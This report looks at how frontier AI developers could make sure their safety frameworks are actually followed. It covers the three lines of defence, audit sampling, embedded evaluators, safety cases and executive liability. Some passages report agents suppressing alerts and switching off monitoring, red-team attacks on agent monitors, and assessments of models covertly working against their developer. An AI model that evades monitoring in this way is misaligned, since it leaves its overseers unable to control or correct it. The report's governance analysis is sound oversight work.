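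The safety team may also end up supporting managers without challenging them. Under Schuett's proposal, the second line writes templates, runs training and gives advice. Managers ask for this help and are grateful for it, but they don't ask to be challenged, so a busy team can easily spend all its time on support. Arndorfer and Minto add that risk teams in banks may formally report to the board but deal with senior managers every day, and can gradually come to share the risk-takers' views.

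Even a team that does ask questions may accept poor answers. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, held unauthorised positions for more than a year. The bank's back office and risk control staff asked him several times about irregularities in his trades. He lied, and nobody pressed him hard enough to find out. Arndorfer and Minto blame a lack of skill and expertise in such teams, whose staff were considerably more junior than traders and paid considerably less.

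A safety team with its own access to the records is harder to mislead, because it can check a manager's answer against what the models did. Schuett cites research suggesting that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. The Parliamentary Commission wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board and much stronger protection for their independence. A developer could also have some people help with the monitoring system and others challenge it, though this may be difficult if only a few employees understand the system.

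The objection that the model blurs responsibilities is harder to answer, because the model does involve more people. Schuett quotes a criticism that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that some banks placed risk specialists inside the front-line business, but found this costly and ended up with a top-heavy first line. Many banks, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, then revised their arrangements by adding intermediate lines or by assigning staff by what they do rather than by department.

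Sorting by activity seems the better of those two fixes for a developer. For each control, the company would record who operates it, who sets the standard and who tests it. The other fix, an extra line between the head of the run and the safety team, would give both of them someone else to rely on.

The model does have defenders. FMSB's *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for wholesale financial markets, calls it "a force for good" but also lists many things that go wrong in practice and ways firms might prevent them. A senior risk manager at a large US bank told Risk.net that the model was about 80 per cent of the way to maturity, up from 30 per cent a few years earlier. This is one insider's impression and does not show that banks now run less risk.

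Schuett thinks the criticisms are serious but don't discredit the model as a whole, and that earlier scandals may reflect poor implementation. He may well be right, but a supporter can blame any failure on poor implementation, which makes the model very hard to test. A developer would learn more by tracking something specific, such as how long gaps in monitoring last and whether the control's owner or someone else finds them.

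### Would a fourth line help?

Arndorfer and Minto want to add a fourth line to the model for banks and insurers. It would consist of external auditors and the officials who supervise financial institutions. Both groups would work more closely and share more information with internal auditors. Arndorfer and Minto acknowledge that poor communication among these groups could create new problems, and Schuett cites the objection that extra lines would make the model too complicated.

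UBS and Société Générale already had external auditors and supervisors when their controls failed. The proposal therefore depends on outsiders being better informed and better coordinated than those at the two banks were.

The Parliamentary Commission found that auditors had failed to expose the dangers building up in banks' accounts, and that regulators had accepted narrow conformity to rules as proof of prudence. Banks had in effect handed responsibility for compliance to the regulator. The head of a training run could do the same with an outside assessor, by treating a favourable report as the end of their own duty. A fourth line would be most useful against weaknesses that the first three share, such as their dependence on the same chief executive, but it can't replace an owner who notices that 40 workloads have stopped sending records.

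### When AI agents do the first line's work

AI agents can now do some of the work that a control owner is responsible for. An agent might write the launch software, restart failed workloads overnight or read the monitoring records. OpenAI, for example, already runs coding agents on its own systems. Most of the supports described above would not influence an agent, because it has no bonus or career to lose.

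COSO's guidance keeps a person in charge by giving each workflow run by agents a "process steward". It also requires the organisation to define who must approve changes to the workflow. In one of its examples, an AI system sends documents from an internal audit to a junior employee because somebody mislabelled the reviewers' expertise. The steward responds by adding a second check for high-risk documents.

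In its guidance on generative AI, COSO recommends a chart showing who is responsible for each important element of a system, such as its prompts and data sources. One of the guidance's five authors works at Meta (Lamb, 2026, *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*), but most of the examples are business tasks such as accounting and contract review. A frontier developer has an additional difficulty, because one team may maintain the agent while another gives it work.

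For a training run, such a chart could make the first team responsible for how the agent is set up, and the head of the run responsible for the result and for what they let the agent do. If the agent rewrites the launch software and breaks the monitoring check, the head of the run would be as responsible as if an engineer had made the mistake.

COSO also recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve its output. An agent that changes the launch software should therefore not approve its own change. A second copy of the same model is a weak substitute for another reviewer because it may well overlook the same things. COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, but a developer would first have to check whether models it trained with similar data and methods are independent.

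The owner has to be careful with evidence that agents produce. Suppose an agent reads the records and reports that all 400 workloads are monitored, and the manager signs the monthly confirmation because of that report. In COSO's terms, the manager is relying on the AI system. For controls over financial reporting, COSO would expect the company to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain any sampling, and keep enough evidence to support the conclusion. If the manager instead has someone repeat the check on a sample of workloads, the company relies less on the agent and may need less evidence about it.

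Nobody can check everything that agents do. Suppose agents make 600 changes to a run's software in a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 200 hours, a week's work for five people. If only 15 changes affect the monitoring check, one person can review those in five hours and then sample the rest. This fits COSO's advice to match human review to the risk.

Picking out those 15 changes may be the hard part. In the worked example, the update that cut off 40 workloads only changed where the records went, so a reviewer might not have recognised it as a change to the monitoring. This is another reason to compare the two lists continuously, which catches the gap whatever caused it.

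COSO's guidance mainly covers AI systems that make mistakes or that outsiders manipulate, though it also mentions agents with too much freedom to act and the need to monitor the monitoring systems themselves. Frontier developers must also plan for a more troubling case, because OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The control owner therefore has to make sure that no agent has permission to alter the check, the records or the alerts, even if that permission would speed up repairs.

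Bank executives told the Parliamentary Commission that they had not known what was happening below them. The head of a training run with hundreds of agents could say the same, perhaps more truthfully, because no person can follow that much work in detail. It is reasonable to ask the manager which permissions they granted, which changes they had a person review, and what they did when an alert came in, but not to blame them for every action an agent takes.

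## Which assurance methods can detect a framework that is not being followed?

The head of a training run can tell the board that every launch had monitoring, and may sincerely believe it. Assurance means that someone else confirms it from evidence. Frontier developers gave several outside groups access during 2026, but most of these groups examine models, and a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether managers followed the rules.

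### Testing a model and auditing its managers

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and then published a summary, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve first. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, let it read the model's raw chain of thought, and answered a questionnaire. METR then began to measure how long a software task the model could complete.

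A test of the model can show that it is dangerous, but not whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group saw the results before the launch or whether anyone had switched on the safeguards the group recommended. To find that out, an auditor would start from the rule and ask for the records it should have produced, such as the dated Capabilities Report, the group's advice, the chief executive's decision and the software's settings on launch day.

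If tests underestimate a model's danger, managers might follow every step and still release a dangerous model, and the audit would find nothing wrong. Managers might also skip a step for a model that turns out to be harmless. The model test would then find nothing wrong, and they would be more likely to skip the step again.

Developers have mostly paid for tests of models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations that support claims about frontier models' capabilities and safeguards, and did not include managers' decisions in that description. A month later, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* reported little evidence that any assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks. Developers' published security certificates support narrower technical claims.

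That paper sorts audits into three levels. A model-level audit tests what the model can do and whether its refusals hold up under attack. A system-level audit covers the systems and processes around the model, including access controls, logging and incident response. A governance-level audit covers release gates, escalation and overrides. Bypassing or waiving the monitoring check need not leave a trace in the model, but if engineers bypass it, the logs will probably show that, and if an executive waives it, the evidence will be in the approvals.

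### What a random sample can find

Auditors can't inspect every launch, so they usually inspect a random sample. Suppose the monitoring check fails in a share p of launches, and each failure is independent of the others. A sample of n launches contains no failures with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the check fails in 5 per cent of launches, a sample of 25 launches has about a 72 per cent chance of including a failure, and a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance. If the check fails in 1 per cent of launches, a sample of 59 has only a 45 per cent chance, and the auditor needs to sample 299 launches to reach 95 per cent.

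Finding no failures in 59 launches makes a failure rate above 5 per cent unlikely, but the developer promised more than that. If 400 workloads are running, a dozen could still be unmonitored.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, the 95 per cent chance falls to about 78 per cent. An auditor who samples signed forms instead of logs may have no chance of detecting a failure.

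An auditor can also miss a failure by drawing the sample from the wrong list. For eleven months, Anthropic's weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations. An auditor who sampled conversations from the filters' own log during that time would not have found the gap, because the log did not include the missing conversations. The auditor would have needed a list from another system, such as the one that stores all conversations.

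Failures also tend to cluster around deadlines, when engineers bypass checks, so a sample from a quiet fortnight will look better than the year as a whole. An auditor can spread the sample over the year and include extra launches from the busiest weeks.

Sampling is of little use for checking release decisions because there are so few of them. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, approve between two and four Risk Reports a year. If they wrongly approved one of four, an auditor who examined one at random would have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. An auditor who examined the three sound decisions would also learn little about the fourth, because it concerns a different model, with different evidence and perhaps a more urgent launch date.

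An auditor therefore has to examine every release decision, which is practical when there are only four. The auditor would check that the required evidence existed before each decision, that objections reached the people deciding, and that the promised safeguards were running at launch. The last check may still require sampling, since one release can depend on thousands of monitored sessions.

### Checks by managers and the safety team

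Managers' self-assessment needs few resources and can run every day. The control owner checks that every running workload is sending records, and confirms the result each month. The owner has full access but no independence, so this isn't strictly assurance, although the other methods rely heavily on the records it produces. Self-assessment misses problems the owner doesn't know about, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters, or would rather not report.

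The safety team, in the second line, can test the check directly. It might disconnect the monitoring from a trial session and see whether the software withholds the tools. It can also read the raw records instead of the manager's summary. But it may be too lenient in assessing a standard it wrote, and it is badly placed to report that the chief executive ignored the framework.

Outsiders can make this kind of testing tougher. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This was a test of design effectiveness, so it didn't measure how often staff leave the monitoring off.

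### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses "internal audit" in the corporate governance sense, meaning the third line, a separate function that reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. People often use the term more broadly, for any check that a company's own staff carry out. In the narrower sense, attacking its own filters every week does not by itself give a developer an internal audit function.

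The reporting line affects what the auditors examine as well as who reads their findings. The head of the function, often called the chief audit executive, proposes a plan and the board approves it, so a head of research who doesn't want recent waivers examined can't simply remove them from the plan. At OpenAI, such a function could report to the Safety and Security Committee.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes three ways to staff internal audit. An in-house team keeps sensitive information inside the company and gets to know its systems, but its members depend on the company for salaries and careers. An outside firm can seem more independent, but more people see sensitive material. The paper favors a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. This suits a frontier developer because the executive can reserve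 the most sensitive material for employees and hire expertise the company lacks. But if the executive is weak, the specialists may never see the part of the company that most needs examining.

How often to audit depends on how quickly the findings go out of date. According to a 2024 estimate cited in the paper, major models came out about every 110 days, so an annual audit of one model would often be finished after three newer ones had been released. The options include annual, half-yearly or quarterly audits, quick reviews after an incident, and continuous auditing by software. More frequent audits take up more of the development and safety teams' time.

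The paper recommends auditing different subjects at different frequencies. It predicts that findings about models will go out of date fastest, because new methods of attack keep appearing, and that findings about governance will last longest, because governance structures rarely change. The prediction about models is convincing, but the one about governance fits the frontier developers of 2026 badly. Anthropic's scaling policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in about five months, so an audit of decision rights from February might have described rules that no longer existed by July. For these companies, it would be safer to repeat the governance audit whenever the framework changes.

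Access is the most sensitive design choice. Auditors who see only policies and organisation charts can confirm that the framework exists, but to learn whether engineers follow it, they need interviews, incident records, logs and sometimes code. The paper suggests giving different auditors different levels of access, having them work in a secure room, and limiting how long they have access and how much they can read.

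An auditor needs few technical secrets to examine a release decision. The dates, approvals and written objections don't show how to build the model, although they may reveal commercial plans. Protecting intellectual property is therefore a better reason to limit an audit of the training code than to refuse an audit of whether managers followed the rules.

Senior managers can also capture the audit function, so that auditors serve the people they should be checking. Schuett lists this among the method's main limitations, along with added friction and reliance on individual auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. Capture can happen without threats, because an auditor who hopes to join a product team has a reason to phrase findings gently. A head of audit has a similar reason if the chief executive sets their bonus.

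Directors can look for signs of capture by comparing draft audit findings with the final versions, asking why the audit plan never includes release decisions, and meeting the head of audit without executives in the room. These precautions are weaker in a founder-led company if directors are reluctant to challenge a founder.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These findings are encouraging, but the link may exist because careful companies are more likely both to pay for good auditors and to avoid fraud. None of the studies concerns frontier AI developers. It is easier to defend Schuett's more modest claim that internal audit can give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and of how well the company manages them.

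### Outside auditors

An external auditor checks a company against criteria fixed in advance, as an accounting firm checks accounts against an accounting standard. Many safety frameworks are too vague for this. An auditor could give a firm opinion on whether a company kept a promise to record every session in which a model uses tools. But a company that promised "appropriate" safeguards could pass without changing anything, because the auditor would have little to check.

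*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes eight connected design principles for a long-term system of external audits. One argument for such a system is that society would not have to rely entirely on governments for the necessary technical expertise and speed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the White House Accord of September calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them. She runs a company that sells AI assurance, so stricter standards would probably bring it business, but her examples are sensible: a firm that helped design a control shouldn't audit it, and customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system.

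Desai also observes that technical evaluators understand models and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work. Some organisations are trying to combine the two kinds of expertise. The US accountants' institute AICPA and the AI certification body AIUC now offer a standard examination of a company's controls alongside quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

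An external audit depends heavily on what the company shows the auditor, and when. An auditor who visits for three weeks in October can read the logs from July but will have trouble reconstructing a conversation that nobody wrote down.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months, which gives them a better chance of hearing such conversations. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said these evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations. It promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table draws mainly on the announcements that thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat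 Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
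| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of model versions, behaviour and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests in post-training | Six weeks; selected models, test results, safety case documents and approved researchers | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
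| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's internal models and systems; length not public | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

As thezvi points out, none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR can decide what to look for within the selected training run, but it cannot judge whether managers should have allowed the run to start. Goodfire will help OpenAI find and fix faults, which is useful but closer to the work of the first or second line than to an audit. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results inform release decisions. This assessment comes closer to examining managers than anything else OpenAI announced.

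Critics object most strongly to the limits on contact with staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

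Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

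OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get a company statement about things they learn informally (Boise State Public Radio).

The reply is somewhat convincing for the work these assessors are doing. A researcher can look for signs of deception in a model's training records without reading anyone's messages, and a formal statement from the company is firmer evidence than a remark over lunch. The reply would be much less convincing for an audit of managers, because the auditor needs witnesses such as an engineer who saw an executive let a check pass without scrutiny. That engineer may not want to speak if the company has to be told about the conversation first.

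### What METR may see at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged information.

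Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Days before Anthropic agreed to these terms, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

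METR is the only organisation in the highest of three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to similar redactions.

These terms would let METR examine whether Anthropic keeps to its scaling policy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announces a partnership with the consulting firm, lists checking that a developer keeps its safety commitments among the things embedded evaluators can do. But the exception for privileged information could keep METR from reading the best account of why a safeguard failed at Anthropic. Companies often investigate a serious breach through their lawyers,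 as OpenAI did when its outside lawyers retained CrowdStrike, and the findings can then be privileged.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. This is a good reason not to call the arrangement an audit of the whole company, but six people could examine a few release decisions a year if they made that their job.

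### Who counts as independent?

An evaluator's independence depends partly on money. In September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions. Frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its payment should not depend on its findings (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

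Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture's evaluators may do excellent technical work, but a report that embarrassed Anthropic could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee.

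METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has nevertheless questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is small, and most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked or studied with someone at a developer. Forbidding all such ties would leave very few qualified evaluators, so disclosing them is more practical.

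Commercial interests can be less obvious. Apollo is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a social purpose, and it sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents (Apollo Research's *About Apollo*). It might benefit if its findings made developers want more monitoring. Reportedly, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it did not sell. The blogger thezvi, who relays the report, still thinks the new arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

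Another problem is that the developer chooses the evaluator. Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Both arrangements give the outsider a desk and access, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may read. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even if it isn't paid. Some researchers count any assessor under contract to the developer as internal. Schuett notes that this definition would make METR an internal auditor.

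OpenAI's control over the publication of evaluators' findings has loosened somewhat. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say over which findings from evaluators went into its system cards, the documents it publishes with its models. Under its new agreement with Apollo, it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. It can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, which would make the conclusion based on that evidence easier to dismiss.

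Readers can judge these arrangements only if assessors disclose them. *Audit Cards* (2025), which drew on 28 earlier works about AI evaluations, proposes that assessors report who carried out each assessment, its scope and methods, what resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. For an audit of a safety framework, the most useful addition would be a list of what the assessor asked for and did not get.

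### Safety cases

Under OpenAI's September proposal, managers would have to produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A missing safety case would be easy to detect.

The developer writes its own safety case, so it provides assurance only when someone else tests it. Apollo's work at OpenAI shows how that might happen. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider can test each of these claims against records much more easily than a general statement that the model is safe.

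None of the four claims is about managers. A safety case could argue convincingly that monitors would catch a deceptive model, and a manager could then run the model with the monitors off. To help detect this, the case would also have to claim that monitoring has covered every session since training began, and link that claim to the current records. It would also need to lapse when the records stopped arriving. Otherwise, people could sign it without reading it, as they did with the Nimrod safety case.

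Apollo argues that verifying a safety case requires deep and persistent access. Its own pilot lasts four months, but a frontier developer changes its models and software continuously. A safety case that Apollo checks in January may describe a system that OpenAI no longer uses by June.

### Reports from staff

Employees sometimes see things that leave no record, such as a manager asking for a waiver by telephone. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January lets staff report legal violations and "intentional violations" of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. It also classes retaliation as misconduct. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers, judged it the most comprehensive such policy at any frontier developer (AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026)).

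The word "intentional" weakens internal control because an engineer who finds that a filter has been off for months will usually not know whether anyone meant it to be. OpenAI partly makes up for this by inviting staff to report behaviour even if they are unsure it counts as misconduct. Contractors, however, are expected to go to their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

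Anthropic's reporting route bypasses the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have approved the decision being reported. This is better than sending every report to the officer, but an executive still receives the report, and the board's quarterly updates could come too late if the breach concerns a release planned for the following week. Schuett suggests that internal audit could act as a contact point for whistleblowers, which would let staff reach the board without going through management.

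A policy against retaliation works only if employees believe it. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had been closely involved in the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The public record doesn't settle whether the company had good grounds, but other employees now have a reason to hesitate before speaking frankly to an outside assessor.

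Staff reports also miss breaches that nobody notices or that everyone has come to accept. A year without reports could mean that employees follow the framework, that they are afraid to report breaches, or that launching without monitoring has become normal.

### The seven methods compared

The table gives the usual form of each method. Individual developers could grant more access than this, or less.

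| Method | What it examines | Evidence | Access | Independence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' self-assessment | The manager's own controls | Daily records and signed confirmations | Full | None | Faults the manager doesn't see or wants to hide |
| Second-line testing | Whether controls meet the safety team's standard | The team's own tests and raw records | Wide, if the team can read records directly | Separate from the run, but part of management | Errors in its own standard; decisions by its superiors |
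| Internal audit | The first two lines, including release decisions | Samples, files and interviews | Potentially unrestricted | Reports to the board, but managers can capture it | Technical faults beyond its expertise |
| External audit | Compliance with criteria fixed in advance | Documents, samples and interviews | Whatever the contract allows | Outside the company, which usually pays | Vague promises; unrecorded decisions |
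| Embedded evaluators | So far, mainly models and safeguards | Training records, model tests and staff | From narrow to almost that of an employee | Varies with funding, selection and publishing rights | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Safety cases | Whether a system is safe enough for a stated use | A written argument and test results | Full for the authors, limited for reviewers | None until someone else tests the case | Departures from the conditions it assumes |
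| Staff reports | Whatever employees notice | Testimony and internal documents | Depends on the employee's job | Depends on who receives the report | Faults nobody notices or dares to report |

Detecting the failures of 2026 would have required different methods. Second-line testers or internal auditors could have found the gap in Anthropic's filters by comparing two lists, but testing the model would not have revealed it. At OpenAI, a good reporting channel could have brought the late-May sighting to someone who had the power to stop the tests.

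OpenAI's decision to let the run continue on June 27 is a harder case. If no rule required the on-call staff to stop it, an auditor who checked only for compliance would have found no violation. Finding that weakness would have taken someone allowed to criticise the rules, such as an internal auditor assessing their design.

When a developer uses several assurance methods, each assessor may assume that another has looked. Schuett recommends coordinating internal and external assurance to avoid overlaps and gaps. For a frontier developer, the most important part of such a plan would be naming who examines each release decision. OpenAI's four agreements don't give anyone that job. METR has broad enough access at Anthropic to do it, but the published terms don't require it to.

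## Does making executives answer personally for controls improve them?

Even if an outside assessor finds that an executive ignored a safety framework, the executive may face little personal risk. In finance and company law, legislators and judges have tried to raise that risk by holding named people responsible for controls. US law requires executives to sign an attestation that controls are effective. British financial regulators hold a written list of each senior manager's responsibilities, and in Delaware shareholders can sue directors and officers who neglect oversight. The best evidence comes from US company accounts, and it supports independent audits of controls more strongly than executive attestations.

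### What US executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that they have read each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position.

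In the same certificate, the two executives accept responsibility for controls, which makes it harder for them to claim later that controls were another department's job. They confirm that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to the people who write its public reports. They also confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in controls, and about any fraud by employees with a significant role in those controls.

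Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million. Prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew in either case, because an honest mistake is not a crime.

Convicting an executive under the certification rules can be very hard. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under them. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy on every count. A civil court, where the standard of proof is lower, later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

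Under section 304, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can make the two executives repay a year's bonuses and share-sale profits if misconduct, even by others, forces the company to correct its accounts. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting at the end of each year against a recognised framework, usually COSO's. Management can't call the controls effective if it finds a material weakness. An independent auditor then tests the controls and gives its own opinion, though smaller companies are exempt from this step.

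### What the signatures and audits changed

When section 404 took effect in 2004, US companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors could delay complying. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this threshold to compare otherwise similar companies. Some companies had kept themselves small to avoid the rule, so he used each company's size in 2002 to predict whether it would have to comply. Compliance made reported earnings more conservative, which suggests that managers were less able to overstate their profits. It also nearly doubled audit fees and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

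The comparison is strong, but it does not test the effect of personal liability, because executives on both sides of the threshold had to sign the certificates under sections 302 and 906. The difference Iliev measured therefore came from assessing and auditing the controls.

An SEC order from the summer of 2002 better isolates the effect of the signature. It required the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices did not react, either for companies whose executives certified or for those that missed the deadline. Share prices are an indirect measure, since investors may already have known which accounts to distrust.

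In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) tested whether attestations gave warning of real problems by studying companies that later corrected accounting errors caused by weak controls. Only about 32 per cent had reported the weaknesses while their accounts were still wrong, and the share fell over time. Large companies and those that needed outside capital were less likely to report, which is a bad sign for frontier developers.

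The sample leaves out companies that found and fixed a weakness before it caused an error, so it understates what section 404 achieves. Even so, about two-thirds of the companies in the sample had problems that investors could not have learned about from the companies' control reports.

An auditor's involvement seems to improve controls. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that small companies exempt from the auditor's opinion saved $388 million in fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings by leaving control problems uncorrected. The earnings estimate depends on much more modelling than the fee estimate, but it suggests that managers who assess their own controls leave some costly problems uncorrected.

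### The UK's written responsibilities

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called for a single person to hold each key responsibility. This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most UK financial firms.

A senior manager needs regulators' approval before starting the job. The firm submits a statement of responsibilities setting out what that person is accountable for, and larger firms also draw up a map of how everyone's responsibilities fit together. Each year, the firm itself certifies that staff below that level who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

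If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that part of the business. It must show that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement in 2016 before regulators had used it.

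Carlos Abarca's case shows what reasonable steps can mean in practice. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed, and many of them could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 in 2023 for relying on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. An executive at Anthropic who accepted an evaluation partner's word that a test was offline would have been in much the same position.

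Penalties for individual senior managers are rare. The consultancy Bovill reported in 2021 that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, had opened 34 investigations into senior managers in five years and fined one of them. That manager was Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, whom regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. His offence was personal misconduct, so the case is weak evidence of whether managers look after their controls.

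A low count could mean that managers behave better because they fear the regime, or that regulators struggle to prove cases. The Prudential Regulation Authority favoured the first explanation in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on behaviour. But the Authority was asking firms it supervises about its own rules, and the evaluation had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

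The government has since decided that the regime is too burdensome. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes meant to halve the burden. These would require advance approval for fewer jobs and end the statutory certification of other staff. The FCA also proposed letting firms update statements of responsibilities in batches instead of after each change. Batching suits a bank with stable departments much better than a frontier developer, where a manager might start and finish a training run between two updates.

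The British model specifies what managers below the chief executive are responsible for, which Sarbanes-Oxley leaves open. Under that model, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would need a statement of responsibilities, and the head of a large training run might need one too. If monitoring failed, the regulator would already know whom to question and what that person had agreed to do.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

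Many large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts hold directors and officers to a duty of oversight. Shareholders usually enforce this duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

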